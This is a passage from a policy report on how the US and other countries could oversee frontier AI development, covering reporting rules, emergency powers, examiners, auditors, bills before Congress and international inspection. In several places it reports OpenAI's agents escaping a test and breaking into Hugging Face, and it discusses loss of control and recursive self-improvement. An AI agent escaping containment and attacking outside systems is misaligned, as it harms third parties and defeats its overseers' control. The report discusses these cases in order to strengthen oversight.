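The dispute over Fable 5 suggests how an agency's powers could be graduated. An agency could have set Anthropic a deadline to repair the weakness. If that failed, it could have ordered the company to disable the affected function or exclude certain customers, and to suspend the model only if those measures also failed. Congress would have to let the agency act before a release if these powers were to cover internal deployment and tests as well. The FRONTIER Act would do this by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend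 or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Other bills would give the power to different agencies. Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make the NSA's voluntary review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

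The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president could use such powers against companies he dislikes or to censor models whose answers displease him. Cato, a libertarian think tank, wants a clear threshold for action and says the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. It cites a draft law from Anthropic with the same threshold as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

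After the events of 2026, this objection is hard to dismiss. But the Commerce Department has already shown that it can shut down a model without a new statute, so refusing to pass one would not remove that power. Congress could replace it with a narrower power by requiring written reasons, making each order lapse within weeks unless a court extends it, and banning the use of export law for the same purpose. Anthropic's threshold would help less than Cato hopes, because someone would have to estimate the likelihood of 50 deaths in advance, and a judge would have to weigh disputed technical evidence.

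The choice of agency also matters. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the June order, would hold the emergency power and appoint the Under Secretary who runs the new system. A commission whose members serve fixed terms, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would be somewhat harder for a president to direct.

The agency might come to serve the interests of large companies. Rasser replies that the present arrangement is worse, because in June one company's unverified claim led the government to shut down another company's product. He is right about June, but this does not show that a new agency would stay independent. It would need technical staff who can check developers' claims themselves, and rules on what jobs officials can take after they leave. NIST's testing centre has many of the right skills but a small budget, while the NSA has more money and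 a stronger interest in keeping its findings secret.

Delay is another danger. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline. This would protect companies from endless reviews, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. Since nobody can recall published weights, the agency would have to review open-weight models before release.

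### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which has no named author, proposes that the government classify models by how dangerous they are. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the danger levels and the safeguards for each, then publish both within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test the levels against real incidents.

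The proposal is based on two existing safety systems. The Energy Department classifies its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could harm people beyond the site, across it or only close by. Laboratories use four biosafety levels, ranging from open-bench work with harmless microbes to work in sealed suits with viruses such as Ebola. An equivalent rule for AI might require anyone testing a model that can break into well-defended networks to keep it off the internet and monitor it continuously. The rule would apply from the first test, regardless of who paid for the work or whether the company planned to release the model.

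Measuring the hazard is harder for AI. The Energy Department can largely work out a facility's hazard category from the amount of radioactive material it holds. No comparable calculation exists for an AI model, because its abilities are uncertain until someone tests it and can grow with further training. A developer would have to start with a provisional hazard level based on its training plans and revise it as results came in.

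Federal examiners would check the safeguards from inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models during development. Of the six options, this one covers the most stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and bank regulators keep teams at the largest banks. Congress would have to authorise the inspections by statute, and the proposal would limit the examiners to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions.

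Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something close to this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his outline of 30 November would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", require safety tests, and let the government block unsafe models. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. An evaluator would have to be inside the company to notice that the wait had been too short.

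On-site examiners do not guarantee that a company will fix its problems. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI examiners would need the authority to stop a test as well as report concerns about it. They would also need to be as skilled as the engineers they examined, who earn far more than civil servants. The nuclear commission moves inspectors after several years so that they do not grow too close to a plant's staff, and AI examiners would probably have to move sooner.

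Giving more people access to a model also gives spies more people to target. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that the leading laboratories are at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Examiners should therefore work on the company's own machines and take no weights away. They could also check the company's security, which would be one of their most useful jobs while security is at that level.

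Written rules in this field may go out of date within months. Congress can partly avoid this by defining the levels by the harm a model could do and letting agencies revise the tests. The FRONTIER Act partly conflicts with this approach because it would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, even though better methods keep reducing the computation a dangerous model needs.

Scientists might object that hazard levels would harm open research. The lower levels need not, since a student with a small model would face no more requirements than a biologist with baker's yeast. The highest levels would conflict with open research, because protecting weights from theft makes no sense if the developer may publish them, and many academics rely on open-weight models because companies do not let them examine closed ones. Officials could require companies to give vetted researchers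 access to closed models on secure computers. They could also lift the ban on publishing weights when equally capable ones were already available, as the satellite rules do for images.

The last part of the framework would require documented risk assessments and independent tests before high-risk military AI systems are used. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government, and could face lawsuits for knowingly hiding them. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. Commercial models do not fit that rule well because the Pentagon did not write their specifications. A clear statute would therefore help both sides. Disclosure would also help civilians, but only if the Pentagon shared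 information about defects in models that hospitals and banks also use.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Developers publish a good deal about their own safety work, but Brundage (2026) and co-authors from universities, companies and research groups observe that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the claims are accurate. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

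The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was good enough. This organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would examine internal use as well as releases.

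The trigger is the developer's size, measured over three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Incident reports; public report at release |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, registration, annual audit, quarterly risk summaries |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed organisation |

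These thresholds protect universities and small companies, and partly address the complaint that regulation favours big firms. But the requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $10 billion of investors' money on a model and sold nothing would need neither an audit nor a safety framework, even though its work would be internal and hidden from outsiders. Dropping the revenue threshold would bring such laboratories under the requirements.

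The developer would still choose and pay its assessor, but the bill bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Assessors also have a good reason to be strict, because they can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless they had recommended the right repair and the developer ignored it. Financial auditing shows how much supervision this arrangement needs. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. In 2023 its inspectors found significant faults in nearly half the audits they examined, though they deliberately picked risky ones. The government could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a fee on developers.

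Auditors would also need standards to measure against, and Lorica asks who sets the criteria in such schemes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations insist that the government should set binding standards and that independent auditors should check compliance (ARI, 2026). The bill's regulations could provide such standards if officials wrote specific requirements instead of repeating the test of benefits against risk. Published hazard levels would also work as standards.

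Few qualified auditors exist so far. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The timetable is also slow. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If the bill passed in January 2027, compulsory assessments might not begin until mid-2028, and developers could release several generations of models before then. Incident reporting needs far less preparation, so it should not wait for the rest.

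### Review boards inside companies

AI companies could adopt biology's practice of reviewing dangerous experiments before they begin. American institutions that receive federal money for recombinant DNA research have biosafety committees of at least five people, including two from outside the institution. A similar board at an AI company would approve classes of experiments according to what they might produce. For example, it would review the containment for agents trained to hack, but not routine tests of a chatbot's grammar.

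Companies already have the expertise to assess their models' risks, and some have begun to build a system for doing so. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may examine the results of the company's safety reviews. Amodei would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Lorica finds such reviews practical in principle but doubts that a laboratory can be left to decide whether its own model is safe enough.

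His doubt is justified. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria in a lab, and the university did not report it to the federal government for more than a year. An outside campaign group, not the university's own committee, uncovered the case. The government then suspended the university's work on dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

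The biology committees' authority comes from federal funding, which AI companies mostly do without, so Congress would have to pass a law requiring these companies to have boards. The law could give outside members the right to report disagreements directly to the government and protect company employees on the board from dismissal. Such a board could review far more experiments than any agency could, so resident examiners could concentrate on its hardest decisions and check a sample of the rest.

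### Public ownership

The government could also build frontier models itself, or take over the companies that do. From 1946 to 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, so private firms worked on the government's terms. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any mental task. The commission had in mind giving the leading companies long-term contracts and funding rather than nationalising them.

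A public AI laboratory would give officials access to every stage of development, starting with the choice of data. It would also give them staff who had not gained their experience from a supplier. Congress could create one with an ordinary appropriation. Under the Constitution, the government could take over existing companies only with a statute and fair compensation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills by executive order, even during the Korean War.

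Building a public model would not be enough to bring private ones under control. The government would need a monopoly, and the four largest technology companies alone plan to spend over $700 billion on buildings and equipment this year. A monopoly would also give the most capable models to an administration that has demanded AI for "all lawful uses", with no supplier able to refuse. The Atomic Energy Commission had a lesser version of this conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A smaller public laboratory that builds test models, trains examiners and checks companies' claims would bring many of the benefits at far lower cost.

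### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. The draft combined rules for frontier models with sections on the workforce, education and research. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The July bill kept the frontier rules and still barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports.

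The bill's supporters want one national standard. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". In its letter, ARI asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. Trahan moved towards this position after the elections, and her outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

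| Proposal | Main power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports, audits, licensed assessors, emergency orders | In House committees; Trahan revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | In House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | In House committees since November |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Board to investigate major incidents | Introduced in the House |
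| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Proof of reasonable precautions; power to block unsafe models | In negotiation when reported in September |

The duty-of-care draft that senators were discussing in September would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A general duty goes out of date more slowly than a list of rules, but developers would have to guess what counts as reasonable until officials or courts told them.

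Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the sponsors of the superintelligence ban, think supervision is not enough. Their bill would define superintelligence partly by its ability to speed up AI research, and coding models arguably do that already. Lorica raises the same problem about bans on recursive self-improvement, asking whether it counts if an engineer uses a coding agent to improve the training software. Congress would have to settle what counts before a ban could work.

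### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 seats for them in the House and 56 in the Senate. All the bills above expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so Congress must pass them in December or their sponsors must reintroduce them.

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto.

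Closing these gaps has some Republican support. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Wiblin thinks better protection of model weights could win large majorities, and that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches perhaps could too. He suggests attaching such measures to bills the president has to sign to keep the government running.

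Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against having one in their chamber, to protect their own authority. Compulsory reporting seems the most likely of the six options to become law soon, since it costs little and has sponsors in both parties. A requirement to get a licence before training or releasing a model is much less likely while Trump is president. The new majorities can still summon executives and officials to testify without his signature, and could use that power to find out what the secret review framework contains.

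### The options matched to the gaps

| Option | Trigger | Gaps it could close | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | An incident or dangerous capability | Unreported escapes; risks from internal use; discoveries such as weaknesses in encryption, if the law names them | Anything a company hides; reports alone stop nothing |
| Review agency with emergency powers | A security concern about a frontier model | Improvised use of export law; lack of any power to stop a dangerous test or release | Weights already published |
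| Hazard levels and resident examiners | The model's assessed danger | Training, tests and internal deployment; hidden defects in military AI | Dangers that the tests do not detect |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer's size | Safety claims that outsiders cannot check | Rich laboratories with little revenue, unless Congress drops that test |
| Review boards inside companies | The type of experiment | Dangerous tests that begin without review | A company determined to go ahead, unless a regulator stands behind the board |
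| Public ownership | A government decision to build or take over | Shortage of public expertise; lack of control over design | Private and foreign developers; misuse by the government itself |

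## What can be done across borders?

A federal law would bind developers that train or sell models in the United States, but not a foreign laboratory that does neither. Other governments face the same limit with American companies. Treaties have let foreign inspectors into private factories before, most thoroughly in the chemical industry. The United States and China have so far agreed to little more on AI than to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents.

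### Why national rules leak

People can use models hosted in other countries over the internet, so even if a government restricts its own developers, its residents can still use foreign models. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, offers its models through American cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Published weights are even harder to contain, because one country that allows publication can supply all the others.

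Rules on one country's developers can also help foreign rivals. If American companies had to wait 90 days for a review, Chinese ones could use the time to catch up. The Straits Times reports that Chinese start-ups came much closer to the American leaders in summer 2026. This is a fair objection to long delays but a weak one to safer testing, because better containment at OpenAI in July would have protected Hugging Face whatever Chinese developers were doing.

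A government with a large market can also regulate developers in other countries, as the EU does with its AI Act. But a fine has little effect on a developer with no customers or property in Europe.

### China

China, unlike the United States and Britain, requires approval before many models reach the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers people in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In practice this covers almost every chatbot. The company tests its model on a bank of questions, and a technical standard sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% for those the model should not answer.

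Political censorship is a main purpose of these tests, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they do not cover internal deployment or a test like OpenAI's. The American and European systems have much the same gap.

Since the mid-2010s, Chinese officials have encouraged the armed forces and civilian companies to share technology under a national strategy called "military-civil fusion". A commission under President Xi Jinping has coordinated the work since 2017, and an intelligence law passed that year obliges organisations to assist the security services. A Chinese developer could hardly have argued with the defence ministry in public, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. An army that wants the most capable models has the same conflict of interest in either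 country, but in China no independent court can review its demands.

In 2026 Beijing also began considering limits on foreign access to its best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of concern about American models such as Mythos. Two weeks later, *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was consulting companies about limits on foreign downloads of model weights.

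The ministry published its proposal on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 computing operations, at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the world's leading models. The draft would also ban exports of AI for cyberattacks and of models trained on the data the state considers most sensitive.

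The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but a temporary registration rule took effect on the day of publication. A company must now register before it licenses listed model weights to a foreign user, sells the technology abroad or comes under foreign control. The rule also covers deals already under way.

The Chinese draft uses the same computing threshold as the American control list entry for model weights, which BIS deleted a month after China proposed its own. But the draft is narrower in one respect than the order the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft excludes model services, so a Chinese company could apparently keep answering foreign users' questions from servers in China.

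The ministry also stepped back from the strictest idea reported in July. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source projects would receive automatic licences once they registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Chinese developers could therefore keep publishing weights for now. But the ministry would know about each release in advance and could later make the licences less automatic.

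### Britain

Britain has more expertise in testing AI models than legal power over them. It founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand access or delay a release.

Companies were slow to cooperate at first. Several had promised at Bletchley to let governments test their models early, but in spring 2024 the press reported that most leading developers had not yet done so. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute has since found weaknesses that developers acknowledge in their own reports, so the arrangement is useful when companies take part.

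The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won, but by autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. Since 2022 British ministers have been able to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but that power does not cover what models the companies train.

The institute also depends on the US government, because most of the models it tests come from American companies. The June order against Anthropic, as written, applied to British officials as it did to everyone else abroad. Britain could pass a law to fine companies that refuse tests, but it could not make the US government allow the tests.

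### What earlier agreements could verify

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how international security agreements check compliance and what happened when states broke them. The table also shows whether inspectors enter private companies.

| Agreement | Power to verify | Known failure | Are private companies inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and visit sites | Iran hid nuclear work until 2002 | Yes, under agreements with their governments |
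| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors visit declared plants; any member can request a short-notice inspection of another | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Yes, routinely |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with over 50,000 staff | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | None | Russia has exported parts for weapons to North Korea | Not by Wassenaar; national authorities check exporters |

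Nuclear inspection is a good model for finding large-scale AI training. Like uranium enrichment, training a frontier model takes a large facility full of equipment that few companies can make, and a big data centre uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. The comparison fails once training is over, because inspectors cannot count copies of a file the way they can weigh plutonium. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is being used for, since the same chips can train a hacking model or forecast the weather.

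Biology resembles AI in a less encouraging way, because dangerous experiments can take place in ordinary-looking laboratories. Governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty, but the United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets and doubted that they would catch a cheat, who could work at a site that nobody had to declare. AI companies would also object to the risk to their secrets. The doubt about catching cheats has less force for frontier training, which needs far more equipment than growing bacteria does, but it applies fully to someone misusing downloaded weights.

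Two scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed the Soviet programme, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's. Inspectors had discovered neither. Employees may likewise be the best source on a secret AI project, so one country's laws protecting whistleblowers could also be useful to others.

Wassenaar is closest to AI in subject matter, since its lists already cover software. It is also the weakest of the four at dealing with a member that acts in bad faith. It makes every decision by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia can stay and block updates to the lists.

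### How chemical inspectors work in private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to what an AI treaty would need, because it covers a large civilian industry with valuable secrets. Its inspectorate, the OPCW, chooses which declared plants to visit and carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and isn't making a banned chemical. Managers are allowed to cover equipment or papers unrelated to these checks.

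American law gives companies further protection. If an owner refuses entry, the government needs a warrant. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty does not allow states to refuse short-notice "challenge" inspections. No state is known to have requested one, perhaps because accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step.

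Much of this could carry over to AI. A developer could declare training runs above a threshold, and inspectors could check its safeguards and test results on the company's own computers, without taking any model weights away. The convention also encourages countries to join by restricting trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which is partly why American chemical manufacturers supported it. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members.

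But chemical inspectors have a much simpler job than AI inspectors would. They can analyse residue from a pipe to learn whether a plant has made sarin, which has no legitimate bulk buyers. Legitimate customers do want AI models that are very good at finding flaws in software, and the same ability helps criminals. An AI treaty would therefore have to set rules for handling such models rather than simply ban them, and inspectors would have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Those judgements would be much easier to dispute than a laboratory result.

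### New entries on the Wassenaar list

Members could add the weights of closed frontier models to the dual-use list. An earlier entry shows the risk of careless wording. In 2013 members listed software for breaking into devices because repressive governments were using it against dissidents. Security researchers protested that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. Members narrowed the entry in 2017, and the United States did not put it into effect until 2022.

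Russia could veto an entry for model weights on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, and China is not a member. Governments can avoid the veto by agreeing on identical national controls, as the United States, Britain, Japan and others have done since 2024 for quantum computers and some chip-making equipment. But the United States would then have to promote a control abroad that it has just removed at home. The entry would also not cover internal deployment, dangerous tests or, unless members changed their exemption for public software, published weights. It would close few of the gaps in oversight, though it could make it easier to prosecute the theft or secret sale of weights.

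### Recognising each other's tests

Governments could instead agree to accept the results of one another's model tests. Chemical regulators have done this since 1981 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If a laboratory in one participating country tests a chemical using the agreed methods and quality checks, regulators in the others must accept the data. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

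This division of work would suit AI. European officials who waited months for access to Mythos could have used British results in the meantime, and smaller countries could get reliable evidence without hiring their own experts. Developers would face fewer repeated tests, and fewer outsiders would need access to an unreleased model.

Such trust can break down, as it did in aviation. European regulators had largely relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the regulators did their own review before letting the plane fly again. Regulators should therefore keep the right to repeat a test. They would also need to know how the tests work, but the NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. Close allies might share it in confidence, but a public regulator in Brussels could not easily base a decision on a test it was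 not allowed to see. AI models also change faster than aircraft, so testers would have to state which version and safeguards they examined for each result.

Mutual recognition of test results needs no new treaty organisation, and existing institutes could begin with a few common tests. But it does not require anyone to submit a model. Accepting foreign results matters little until a country requires testing, and testing is still voluntary in Britain and the United States.

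### A body with inspection powers

An international inspectorate could check training, internal deployment and tests directly. Of the three options, only this one could give the American and Chinese governments real evidence about laboratories in each other's countries.

An international AI inspection body would still need someone to enforce its findings. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto to protect Syria. The United States and China, whose AI companies matter most, also have vetoes, so either could block action against itself. The body's members could agree on automatic trade penalties instead, but both governments would have to accept these in advance.

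Wasil and colleagues suggest that a two-country agreement might borrow from the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms. START I allowed each side to keep inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock. Even during the Cold War, an earlier missile treaty allowed Soviet inspectors to be stationed outside a rocket plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules, from 1988. However, those inspectors mainly had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile, whereas an AI model can be sent out of a data centre over a network. The inspections also depended on political relations. Russia stopped them under the last START treaty in 2022, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

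An inspectorate would close more gaps than the other options, but for now it is the least likely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called there for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports, but that falls far short of offering to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors.

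### The US-China dialogue

The US-China dialogue on AI began with a meeting between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When the leaders met in Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though neither government's statement defines an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI.

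*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would be the most useful part of the dialogue for addressing the problems of private development, and a modest first step towards comparable tests. But it might also help a rival improve its models, so both governments will probably be more willing to share their methods for finding dangers than their results.

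Both governments had said the next exchange would take place by the end of November, but it is unclear whether a formal session happened. China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade, another product of the summits, had met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There was apparently no such announcement about the AI dialogue.

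Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first commitment but perhaps not the second. VOA notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

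The incident channel is more practical, but it depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

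The Hugging Face breach shows why company reporting has to come first. OpenAI took eleven days to trace the attack to its own agents. If they had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack, and OpenAI could not have told the White House otherwise during that time. Reporting such escapes to the federal government is still voluntary. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although it did not write that rule for runaway AI agents.

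A channel also works only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular contact between technical staff could help build that habit, even when the leaders do not meet.

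Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with the competition for leadership. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written threshold for reporting incidents would be a realistic aim there, since neither country would have to slow its companies down or admit inspectors.
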